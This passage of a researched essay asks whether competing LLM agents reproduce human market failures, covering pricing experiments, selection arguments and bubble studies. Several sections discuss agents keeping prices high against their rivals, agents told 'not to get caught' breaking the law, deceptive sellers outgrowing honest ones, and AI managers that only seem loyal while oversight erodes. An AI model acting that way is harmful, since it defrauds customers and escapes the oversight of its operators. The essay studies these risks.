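# Do AI agents that compete for growth reproduce human market failures?

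## What market failure means and how agents are compared with people

A market failure occurs when a different set of trades would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. The first known use of the term by an economist was in 1958, but the idea goes back to the Victorian writers John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. The usual causes are poor information, weak competition and harms that nobody has to pay for. Economists developed these ideas for markets of people and firms, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also set prices, write sales pitches and place orders. Researchers have begun to run markets made up of LLMs to see whether they fail in the same ways.

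In one example of a market that works, three buyers would pay at most $10, $8 and $5 for a second-hand book, and three sellers would accept no less than $3, $6 and $9. At a price of $7, two buyers and two sellers trade. The buyers get books worth $18 to them and the sellers give up books worth $9 to them, so the total gain is $9. The remaining seller values the book at $9 and the remaining buyer at only $5, so they don't trade, and no other arrangement would produce a larger total gain.

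Economists call this a competitive equilibrium because at that price buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell. The market can get there without anyone knowing all six numbers. At $9.50, three sellers would compete for one buyer, and the two left without a sale would lower their prices. At $4, three buyers would bid against each other for one book. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic evidence that real people manage this, which comes from Vernon Smith's laboratory experiments of 1962. Traders in those experiments each knew only their own limit, yet they came close to the equilibrium price within a few rounds.

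### Three ways to lose the gains

The argument assumes that buyers and sellers know what they are trading, that no outsider suffers an uncompensated harm, and that no seller can keep the price high. If any of these assumptions fails, some of the gains disappear.

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a trade knows something about quality or need that the other cannot check. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good, worth $8,000 to their owners and $10,000 to buyers, and half are bad, worth $2,000 to their owners and $4,000 to buyers. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $7,000, the average value to buyers, so the owners of good cars keep them and the $2,000 gain from selling each one is lost. Fraud makes the loss worse, but buyers' reasonable suspicion is enough to cause it even when no one lies.

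An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the transaction. A factory spends $6 making something that a customer values at $9, and its waste costs the fishermen downstream $5. The sale goes ahead because the factory and the customer together gain $3, even though the fishermen's loss leaves the whole group $2 worse off.

Markets can also fail when a seller has the power to keep prices high. For example, a lone seller with costs of $2 a unit faces three buyers willing to pay $10, $7 and $4 for one unit. The seller makes a profit of $10 by charging $7, compared with $8 by charging $10 and $6 by charging $4. At the most profitable price, the third buyer goes without a unit he values at $4, even though it costs $2 to make.

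In that last example, $7 is the monopoly price, which maximises the joint profit of all sellers. There is only one seller here, but several could reach the same price by acting together. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no firm can gain by changing only its own price. If two sellers with costs of $2 offer identical goods, the one that charges a cent less gets every customer, so the price ends up at or near $2. If their goods differ, some customers stay with the more expensive seller, and the competitive price is somewhat above cost. A profit margin therefore doesn't prove market failure. Researchers look at where profits fall between the competitive and monopoly levels, often on a scale from 0 to 1.

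Theory does not settle where sellers who compete repeatedly will end up on that scale. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that outcomes close to the competitive price and outcomes close to monopoly can both persist in a repeated pricing game. Finding out which outcome LLM agents will reach therefore requires experiments.

### What agents compete for

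An LLM agent is a large language model that has a goal and acts on its own, for example by setting prices or buying. Software has traded for decades, but Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, distinguish LLM agents from earlier trading programs by their autonomy. Conventional programs on financial exchanges carry out a strategy that a firm wrote in advance, so they attribute any patterns that emerge to the firms. An LLM agent works out much of the strategy itself. Bichler's group makes a related point about pricing software. Older learning algorithms have their objective built in as a formula or an update rule, while an LLM pricing agent gets its objective from its prompt, the written instructions it receives, along with whatever record of past prices the developer chose to show it.

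In these experiments, "growth" means the quantity an agent is instructed or trained to increase, whether that is sales, votes, engagement, market share or profit. Agents compete for it when one agent's gain comes at least partly at a rival's expense. The instruction can be very short. Struski and colleagues explained the market rules to each AI trader, told it to maximise its profit, and left it to weigh a better price against the risk of no sale.

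Other researchers train the model to pursue the goal. Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat the actions that earned reward, and self-play is training in which an agent's rivals are copies of itself. Bichler and colleagues also use "self-play" for copies of one agent that compete in a market without any training. Thousands of rewarded attempts give a model the chance to discover which tricks raise profit, a chance it doesn't get from only reading an instruction to maximise profit.

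The quantity an agent is rewarded for also matters. An agent rewarded for market share has good reason to cut its price and little reason to keep it high, while one rewarded for profit may have the opposite incentive. A finding about agents that maximise profit is therefore weak evidence about agents that maximise votes or clicks, even if "growth" fairly describes both goals.

### How far agents already buy, sell and set prices

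Agents have only recently become able to pay for things. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its always-on agents, the "Dots", complete purchases at online shops. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026), the user sees the items, the total and the card before every purchase and approves it, for example with a fingerprint scan. At first, only Pro subscribers in the United States can use it. OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout also required the shopper to tap "Buy" and confirm the order. The company expects people eventually to let agents handle whole purchases, within a spending cap or a set period. In June 2026 Mastercard introduced a service for payments from one agent to another, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported.

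AI agents place very few orders on Uber and DoorDash. Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told investors that the company handled 320 million rides and deliveries in the last week of October 2026. Agents placed about 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, or fewer than two in a million of the total, according to *智能体叫车、点外卖“水土不服”，优步、DoorDash 高管称没多少人用* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. DoorDash has received a few hundred orders from outside agents in total, compared with an average of three million deliveries a day in 2025, according to etailment's *DoorDash* (2026). One reason may be that agents save people little work. Krishnamurthy said a person needs around 50 seconds to book a ride, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*.

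These counts could be too low. *The Agent Advantage*, by the payments news outlet PYMNTS, reports that none of the surveyed merchants who sell through their own site or app could consistently trace visits from AI tools to completed sales, and 12% could not tell agents from human visitors at all. Still, agents would have made up 1% of Uber's business that week only if Uber had missed more than 6,000 agent orders for each one it noticed.

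Shoppers seem more willing to let an agent advise them than buy for them. More than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*. In a survey by the identity-management company Okta, 31% said they were likely to allow a purchase they had not reviewed, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). These two figures are too far apart for either to deserve much trust, but in both surveys only a minority were willing. Retailers also disagree about agents. Amazon blocks Meta's shopping agent, Muse, which has more than 10 million users according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Walmart allows agents and lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200.

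Sellers have gone further. In September 2025 Amazon announced that its Seller Assistant, a tool for the independent merchants on its site, would plan and take action "with a seller's permission". A year later the company added automations that monitor stock and competitors' prices after the merchant logs off. They recommend or make changes, depending on the merchant's permissions, and the system logs every action, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation*. A trial plugin for Amazon's US stores lets merchants use Anthropic's model Claude to adjust prices, also subject to approval. Facebook Marketplace has offered a more limited tool since March 2026. Despite its headline, PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* (2026) describes software that only suggests a price, based on the seller's photographs.

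It is unclear how much difference the merchant's approval makes. Amazon says that the assistant has hundreds of thousands of active users, who accept more than 90% of its recommendations. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows*, notes that the company gives no method for its user numbers, and the acceptance rate covers advice on stock, listings and advertising as well as prices. If merchants accepted price recommendations at a similar rate, their approval would rarely change the outcome. Quite possibly, though, merchants accept trivial suggestions without much thought and consider the rest carefully.

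In the typical case in late 2026, software proposes a price, a merchant usually makes the final decision, and the customers are human. Experiments in which agents set prices unsupervised are a step ahead of typical practice. Markets where agents sell to other agents are further off, at least in ordinary retail.

### Putting agents beside people

For each market failure, we ask whether it occurs among agents and how often compared with people, whether it has the same cause, and whether the same remedy works.

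Answering the first question properly requires a human benchmark, meaning the result that people produced in the same experiment. People also miss the theoretical optimum, so an agent that misses it by the same amount has introduced no new problem. Struski and colleagues have a benchmark because they rebuilt Smith's market and replaced his subjects with models. Many studies lack one. Bichler and colleagues, for example, compare LLM pricing agents with the competitive price and with older learning algorithms. We can tell from this whether prices are too high, but not whether a human manager would have set them lower.

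Causes are harder to establish because different behaviour can lead to the same price. Two firms may charge too much because each expects the other to punish a price cut, while two agents may do so because neither has found the competitive price. Struski's group warns against confusing these causes. Other researchers had taken high prices combined with repeated one-cent cuts as evidence of collusion, but the group's own traders also moved mostly in one-cent steps, and their markets never fully settled at the competitive price.

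The remedy depends on the cause. The threat of a fine works on a manager because the manager fears it, but it affects an agent only through an operator who rewrites the agent's instructions or switches it off. An operator can also do things to an agent that no employer can do to a manager, such as removing rivals' past prices from its memory. In experiments by Bichler's group, agents that saw the raw price history, including rivals' prices, and posted one price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Prices drifted towards the competitive level when agents worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally issued a set of probabilities over possible prices. If this result holds outside the laboratory, part of the remedy for agents is a design choice with no obvious human counterpart.

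The human side of the comparison also has a gap, because laboratory subjects differ from firms. The subjects are individuals, often students, who play for small sums over an hour or two. Firms have far more money at stake, as well as lawyers, compliance departments and a reputation to lose. Researchers learn about firms mostly from market prices, inspections and court files, but firms' costs are hard to observe, and undetected cartels don't appear in court files. A claim that agents cheat more than people usually means that they cheat more than individuals in a laboratory. Whether they cheat more than firms is a separate question and generally a harder one to answer.

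It is easy to read too much into agent studies, perhaps because they are easy to run. Struski's group ran each of three models ten times. Ten runs of one model are not like ten people, because every run uses the same trained network and the differences come from chance in the model's output and in the order of turns. More runs would give a more precise average for that model but no information about other models. Results also vary with the wording of the prompt, the form of the price history and the rivals an agent happens to face. Bichler's group tested several combinations and says that testing all of them is infeasible.

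Experiments with AI agents often have no real customers. In the strictest of the Bichler markets, a formula gives all demand to the cheapest seller. That works for studying prices but would be useless for studying deception, which depends on whether the customer believes the pitch. Researchers can have another language model play the customer, but then the amount of successful fraud depends on how gullible that model is, and only a comparison with real buyers can show whether it is more gullible than they are.

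Lee and colleagues object more generally that two or three agents haggling over prices are too few to produce the complex dynamics of a real market. This is a serious objection for some failures. For example, a seller's bad reputation has to spread among many buyers before it protects anyone, which cannot happen in a tiny market. The objection is weaker against pricing experiments, because human price-fixing is also mainly a concern in markets with few sellers.

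## Why competition for growth could favour harmful agents

Harmful agents could spread through a market even if nobody wanted them there. Sellers use different methods, and those whose methods bring faster growth gain market share, so their methods become more common. If misleading customers brings faster growth, sellers that do it will gain market share. Economists applied this kind of reasoning to firms long before anyone applied it to AI.

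### Selection among firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how economists can predict what firms do when managers know too little about the future to maximise profit. He argued that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, so the survivors look as if they had planned well. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon all the remaining traffic is on that road, although no driver knew where the petrol was.

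Industries can change in this way. Suppose wages rise and every manager says he has kept the same number of workers. Firms that already relied more on machines now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average firm then uses less labour, although no manager decided to use less.

Alchian compared profit to natural selection, innovation to mutation and imitation to heredity. Firms copy whatever successful rivals seem to have in common, and some discover a better method by copying imperfectly. This process can also spread harmful methods, although he was not writing about those. A firm that makes money by dumping waste in a river can survive and be copied, just like one that makes money by pleasing its customers.

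His account also gives two reasons for caution. A firm can survive on any profit at all, so an honest firm that covers its costs can stay in business while a dishonest rival outgrows it. Firms can also succeed by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, around a hundred pairs would still be playing. If one misleading sales agent out of thousands becomes a market leader, chance may explain its success just as well as its misleading behaviour does.

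Competition can also push sellers who would rather behave well into behaving badly. Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations On Moloch* (2014) describes traps in which one competitor gains an edge by giving up something that all of them value, and the others must give it up too or lose their place to someone less scrupulous. For example, an online seller that exaggerates may take customers from honest sellers until they exaggerate too. Once they all exaggerate equally, nobody has an advantage and buyers know less than before. Every seller might prefer to go back, but any that did so alone would lose customers. Exaggeration spreads here by imitation, which can be much faster than one seller outgrowing another.

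### How fast a harmful practice could spread

When sellers don't imitate each other, their growth rates determine how their market shares change:

next share = current share × own growth factor ÷ average growth factor

Suppose deceptive sellers have 1% of a market and grow by 10% a period, a growth factor of 1.10, while honest sellers have the other 99% and grow by 5%, a factor of 1.05. The average growth factor, weighted by market share, is 0.01 × 1.10 + 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0505. The deceptive sellers' share therefore rises to 0.01 × 1.10 ÷ 1.0505, or about 1.05%, in the next period.

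That change is tiny, but it compounds. The ratio of deceptive to honest business starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10 ÷ 1.05 every period. The two types do equal business after n periods, where (1.10 ÷ 1.05)^n = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05), or about 99. The deceptive share is only 9% after 50 periods but 92% after 150. Honest sellers might not notice a problem, because their business has grown about 125-fold by the time deceptive sellers have half the market.

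The result depends heavily on the length of a period and the size of the growth advantage. Ninety-nine periods last almost 25 years if each is a quarter, but less than two years if each is a week. If the deceptive sellers grew by 5.1% instead of 10%, they would need about 4,800 periods to reach half the market.

Detection can remove the advantage. Suppose customers or regulators have a 3% chance of catching each deceptive seller in each period, and a seller that is caught loses all its business. If there are many deceptive sellers, this removes about 3% of their combined business per period and lowers their growth factor from 1.10 to 1.067.

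| Chance of getting caught each period | Growth of deceptive sellers | What happens to their 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | Reaches half the market after about 99 periods |
| 3% | 6.7% | Reaches half the market after about 286 periods |
| About 4.5% | 5% | Stays at 1% |
| 5% | 4.5% | Falls to 0.5% after about 146 periods |
| 10% | −1% | Falls to 0.5% after about 12 periods |

Enforcement therefore doesn't have to catch most offenders, at least if the penalty is severe. If a seller loses only half its customers when caught, the break-even chance of getting caught rises to about 9%.

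The calculation treats growth rates as fixed, but they rarely are. Deception may work best while it is rare and buyers aren't yet on their guard. If its advantage disappeared once deceptive sellers had 20% of the market, their share would stop growing there. However, suspicious buyers may also avoid honest sellers, as in the used-car example.

### From firms to AI agents

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that hand their management to AI software. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with each other, pursue production for its own sake, and eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things people need to survive. The outcome is the same in a second version, where software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third,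 where some banks automate to keep up and regulators demand more detailed reports.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same outcome regardless of who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Similarly, reforming or shutting down one company would achieve little if its rivals faced the same pressure to automate. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer.

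These are stories, so they are evidence only of what Critch considers possible. They also don't explain why a company run by an AI loyal to its owners would stop benefiting them. Such an AI could reinvest nearly all the company's profits and still set aside enough to keep people fed, which would cost very little in an extremely rich economy. A rival that avoided this expense would grow only slightly faster, and a slight advantage can take thousands of periods to matter. The stories are more plausible if human oversight slows a company greatly, or if the AI managers only seem loyal.

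In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI agents in general. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three because companies will give their agents different goals and restrictions, build new agents from old ones, and make more copies of those that perform well.

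He expects agents with weaker restrictions to win. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that looks profitable. This is plausible, but extra options help only an agent that uses them well. An agent that underestimates the risk of getting caught may do worse than one that never considers breaking the law.

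Copies of agents probably resemble the original more closely than copies of firms do. A manager who wants to copy a successful rival has to guess which of its practices made it successful. A company that owns a successful agent can copy all of it, including tricks that nobody has noticed. However, agents could vary less than firms. If thousands of sellers rent the same few models, their agents may differ little except in their instructions, and a model's developer could correct a fault in every copy at once.

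Hendrycks supports his claim with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. One part of it is the covariance between the trait and the growth factor, divided by the average growth factor. For the deceptive sellers above, this is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 ÷ 1.0505, or about 0.0005, which matches the rise in their share from 1% to 1.05%. The other part covers changes in individuals from one version to the next. Deception can therefore become rarer even while deceptive agents grow faster, if developers remove it quickly enough. In the example, making one deceptive agent in twenty honest each period would be enough.

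Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economic growth has been useful to people so far because companies have needed them as customers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and payments for labour about 60%. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and companies would have less reason to please them. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to those that let AI decide. The fastest-growing companies could then be the ones that served other machines, even if no agent deceived anyone.

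In retail, though, nearly all customers are still human, so a seller that wants to grow usually has to persuade a person to pay.

### Which premises need evidence

The share equation is arithmetic and holds for any two groups that grow at different rates. The other premises are empirical. Agents must differ in how harmful they are, and new versions must inherit the difference. Harmful behaviour must still bring faster growth after customers, competitors and courts have reacted to it, and the advantage must last long enough to matter.

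Agents plausibly differ, and their copies plausibly resemble them. The claim about growth is much less certain, although experiments that train models on audience approval can test part of it. Hendrycks offers some historical evidence that competition has made AI less safe. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is more capable and harder to understand. This suggests that developers will give up some control for better performance. It doesn't show that harmful systems beat harmless ones, because AlphaZero's success didn't depend on causing harm.

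### Competition, reputation and law

Competition also selects against bad products. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a huge advantage because some websites required it and users could not remove it, but it lost to Google's Chrome after years of broken pages and security problems. Competition favoured the browser that worked better, and this example is at least as good a guide to markets as the story about deception.

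Browser users could see when a page failed to load. Buyers find it much harder to judge a food supplement or a financial adviser, so a seller may gain as much from appearing useful as from being useful. Hendrycks expects AI agents to face the same incentive, since people reward them for answers that seem right. Harmful practices should therefore spread mainly in markets where customers can't check quality. The reply also fails when the victim isn't a customer. A factory's customers may be happy with its product even if its waste kills fish downstream.

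Reputation can help when a single buyer can't judge quality, because many buyers can pool their experience. Hendrycks argues that reputation and reciprocity protect people only while AI systems have something to gain from them. He may be right about systems far more capable than any human, but this is a weak objection to reputation in today's shops, where agents need people's money and benefit from repeat orders. A more immediate problem is that a seller with a bad reputation may be able to return under a new name.

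The law works by changing which agents grow, as the detection table shows. A fine does this only if it is large enough or likely enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law. If an illegal practice earns $100 and carries a 5% risk of a $1,000 fine, the expected fine is $50. An agent that cares only about profit will treat that as a cost of doing business.

Governments compete too. In Critch's third story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. But a country can apply its consumer law to everyone who sells to its residents, wherever the seller is based. A company would then gain little by moving abroad unless it was willing to give up those customers.

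Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline, such as the one by Kulveit's group, include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would organise against the decline. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Neither side measures how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička relies on historical comparisons, which he describes as mainly a way of finding recurring patterns. They make it doubtful that society would stay passive, but we can't infer from them whether opposition would come early enough or succeed.

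### Could agents bargain the harm away?

The most hopeful reply is that agents could make bargaining so easy that many externalities would disappear. It rests on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that if bargaining takes no time, effort or money and everyone's legal rights are clear, a business and the people it harms can agree on whatever is best for them as a group.

The factory and its customer in the earlier example gain $3 from an item whose waste costs the fishermen $5. If the factory has a right to pollute, the fishermen could pay it $4 to stop, which would leave both sides $1 better off. If the fishermen have a right to clean water, they would want at least $5 to accept the waste, but the factory and its customer could offer at most $3. Production stops in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays.

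Stopping production is worth $2 to the group, so the deal fails if it costs more than $2 to arrange. Lawyers cost far more than that, but software agents might negotiate for a few cents. Pollution would then no longer help the factory grow, because each item it made would mean either giving up a payment from the fishermen or compensating them. A polluting rival would lose its advantage for the same reason.

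Bargaining can still fail when negotiating costs are low. Each of a thousand fishermen would like the others to pay. If they do pay one factory to stop, another may open and demand the same, so bargaining works better when the fishermen hold the legal right. Somebody also has to enforce the agreement. Bargaining can't prevent undetected fraud, because the victims don't know they have anything to bargain over.

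Cheap agents could also cause congestion by sending far more offers and requests than anyone can handle. If they make it easier for a factory to reach an agreement with fishermen, they may also help rival sellers agree on higher prices.

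## Whether agents reach the competitive price

Markets that are not designed to fail provide a baseline for studying whether agents cheat or collude. People reach the competitive price in these markets surprisingly easily. LLM agents have so far ended up further from it, and one model missed almost half of the possible gains.

### The double auction

In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when someone accepts an offer from the other side. Stock exchanges work this way. Trading rules affect whether people find the competitive price. *Fast Convergence in the Double Oral Auction* (2015) recounts how the economist Edward Chamberlin ran a loosely organised market experiment in which prices did not settle at the competitive level. He concluded that the theory of competition was inadequate. Vernon Smith thought the experiment was a good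 idea with the wrong trading rules, so he used the exchanges' double auction instead. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported six years of these experiments, in which prices usually moved close to the theoretical prediction.

In one of Smith's markets, however, where all the sellers had the same costs, prices settled somewhat above the predicted level. Prices also converged more slowly when one side of the market stood to gain much more than the other, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009).

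Struski and colleagues gave their LLM agents a balanced version of the market, in which neither side has an advantage. The 11 buyers value a unit of the good at $0.75, $1.00 and so on up to $3.25, and the 11 sellers have costs spread over the same range. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade. If the keenest buyer trades with the cheapest seller, the second keenest with the second cheapest, and so on, the gains are:

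$2.50 + $2.00 + $1.50 + $1.00 + $0.50 + $0 = $7.50

The sixth pair gains nothing from trading because both value the good at exactly $2.00. Five trades between the right people therefore capture all the gains, even though the theoretical number of trades is six.

The agents take turns in random order. If the highest bid is $1.50 and the lowest asking price is $2.40, a buyer can offer something in between, such as $1.51, or pay $2.40 and trade at once. Each agent can trade once per round, a round lasts up to 300 turns, and a market lasts five rounds.

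Smith measured how far prices were from equilibrium with a coefficient of convergence:

dispersion = 100 × σ ÷ P

Here P is the equilibrium price and σ is the typical distance of trades from it (the square root of the average squared distance). A dispersion of 10% means trades were typically 20 cents away from $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the $7.50 that traders gained.

| Traders | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
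|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| | Dispersion | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Trades | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| | Dispersion | 27.6% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| | Efficiency | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trades | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| | Dispersion | 20.1% | 22.1% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| | Efficiency | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
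| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trades | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| | Dispersion | 24.7% | 20.6% | 25.7% | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| | Efficiency | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |

After five rounds, GPT-5.4-mini's prices were still as spread out as people's were in their first round. Its trades were typically 23 cents away from the competitive price of $2.00, compared with 7 cents for people. GPT-5.4-mini did improve with practice, as people do, but the two larger models showed no steady improvement. In round 4, GPT-5.4 agents gained only $2.70 of a possible $7.50.

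The average price can hide errors in individual trades. GPT-5.4's trades in round 1 averaged exactly $2.00, although they were typically 40 cents too high or too low.

### Why the smallest model did best

Most agents improved on the best offer by a single cent, which protected their profit but used up the round's turns. If the best bid is $1.00 and the lowest asking price is $3.00, closing the gap one cent at a time takes about 200 of the 300 turns and produces one trade. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap had almost closed before accepting a price. GPT-5.4-mini's buyers moved faster. Nearly 40% of their improved bids were more than 25 cents above the last one, and on average they accepted a seller's price when the gap was still about 25 cents. This cost them a little profit but allowed more trades to go ahead.

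Impatience can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro agents accepted offers across gaps of about 50 cents and still made fewer trades than GPT-5.4-mini agents. Accepting an offer across such a wide gap means trading at whatever price is displayed, which could explain why Gemini's prices were scattered but not why its agents made so few trades.

The time limit also makes the results harder to interpret. Agents knew from the prompt that a cap on orders might end the round, but not how large the cap was, so they could not judge how long to hold out. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades, but they argue that slow convergence is a drawback in itself. That is true if delay does real harm, but a few hundred extra messages might take software little extra time.

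These results also don't establish that small models trade better in general, because the experiment included only one small model and wasn't designed to test size. In an earlier study, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, Jia and Yuan (2024) used the much older ChatGPT-4 in a double auction and also found that it didn't reach equilibrium. They attributed this to its limited ability to learn from feedback.

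Each LLM figure is an average of ten markets, but the human benchmark probably comes from a single session, since Smith's trade counts are all whole numbers. The comparison also lacks a human efficiency figure. A single session could have been unusually good, but much larger samples of people make this an unlikely explanation for the gap. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,000 classroom experiments and found that double auctions reliably produced prices and quantities close to the prediction, even though the students weren't playing for money (Marginal Revolution, *The Supply and Demand Model Predicts Behavior in Thousands of Experiments*, 2020).

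### Bubbles in asset markets

People do much worse when they trade something they can resell. A buyer who thinks a share is overpriced may still buy it if he expects to resell it for more next week. Laboratory markets for such assets are well known for bubbles, in which the price climbs far above the asset's value and then collapses.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran one of these markets with people and with six models from 2023 and 2024. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 each period with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash earns 0.70 in interest each period, which equals the average dividend. A trader who pays 28 for a share earns half as much in dividends as the cash would have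 earned in interest, and loses another 14 if he still holds the share at the end.

In the 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 away from the share's true value of 14 (the square root of the mean squared error of 429.8 that Henning and colleagues report). The LLM agents were far closer. Markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were typically off by 0.7 and markets of GPT-4o by 0.9, while the worst model, GPT-3.5, was off by 5.1. Unlike people, who overpriced the share, Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 for a while. When the six models traded with each other, one market out of three had a noticeable bubble.

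This encouraging result has not held up well. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a similar market with 14 models and 20 periods, and on average the price formed a bubble. Their prompt told the agents that the share was always worth exactly 14, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were typically off by 4.3 and 5.3, about six times as much as in the earlier study. A shorter market and a differently worded prompt should not affect a trader who understands what the share is worth, so the earlier result was probably fragile.

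The models differed widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was typically off by nearly 11, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, was off by 0.2. None of the 14 models did as badly as the people in Henning's markets.

The agents seem to inflate prices for roughly the same reasons as people. After a price rise, they forecast further rises. Ouyang and Sui also had each agent write down its plans and used another model to score these notes for twenty patterns of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the agents more often wrote about following the trend or buying an overpriced share to resell it. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human retail investors do, although the data on humans come from a separate study of real portfolios.

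Prompts could make the bubbles larger or smaller. The average price appears to have been about 17 with the ordinary prompt, 22 when the prompt encouraged agents to ride the bubble, and 15.4 when it discouraged them. An operator can change an agent's prompt more easily than a human trader's instincts, but may not want to discourage the agent from riding a bubble, because each trader hopes to sell before the crash.

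### When different models share a market

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied bubbles in a simpler setting where six agents only forecast prices. Each period, the market price follows from the average of their forecasts for the next one:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 ÷ 1.05 = 60, which is the true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so a shared mistake is almost self-fulfilling. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by more than about 7. An agent that forecasts the true value of 60 while everyone else forecasts 500 therefore earns nothing.

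People formed bubbles in five of six sessions. Among 15 models, o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every market, and Qwen3-32B formed them in 40% of its markets. Prices in the GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash markets stayed at or very near the true value of 60. The other seven models formed no full bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Some models did worse than people. The average price in o3-mini's markets was about seven times the true value, compared with 3.4 times for the human groups.

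Saxena and colleagues suspect that models of middling ability are the most dangerous, because weak models can't work out where a trend is heading and strong ones calculate the true value. Their best evidence is that Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with its reasoning mode on but not with it off. Several strong models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, could identify the original experiment from its instructions, so their performance might partly reflect descriptions of it in their training data. However, none of them could give how high prices rose in the human bubbles.

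Markets were predictable only when all the agents were identical. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the models formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in about half the mixed runs, sometimes after a long quiet period.

The models that had forecast sensibly changed their behavior when they shared a market with less sensible ones. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it began by forecasting 60, but those forecasts earned too little, so it started predicting what the others would predict. It then earned 536 points a period, compared with 388 for its rivals, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously. It slowed the bubbles but earned only 320 points, less than the Qwen agents around it. If operators choose between these two models by earnings, they will choose Gemini 3 Flash, which made the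 market less stable.

### Selling below cost

Prices can also be too low. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, built a market called The Crash in which five LLM firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500, buys stock at $1 a unit and sets its own price. About 30 customers arrive each day. Each looks at a few firms chosen at random and buys from the cheapest. A firm's daily profit is:

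profit = price × units sold − $1 × units bought − $2 overhead − 5% of its cash

The last term is a tax on cash holdings. A firm whose cash falls below zero goes bankrupt and never returns.

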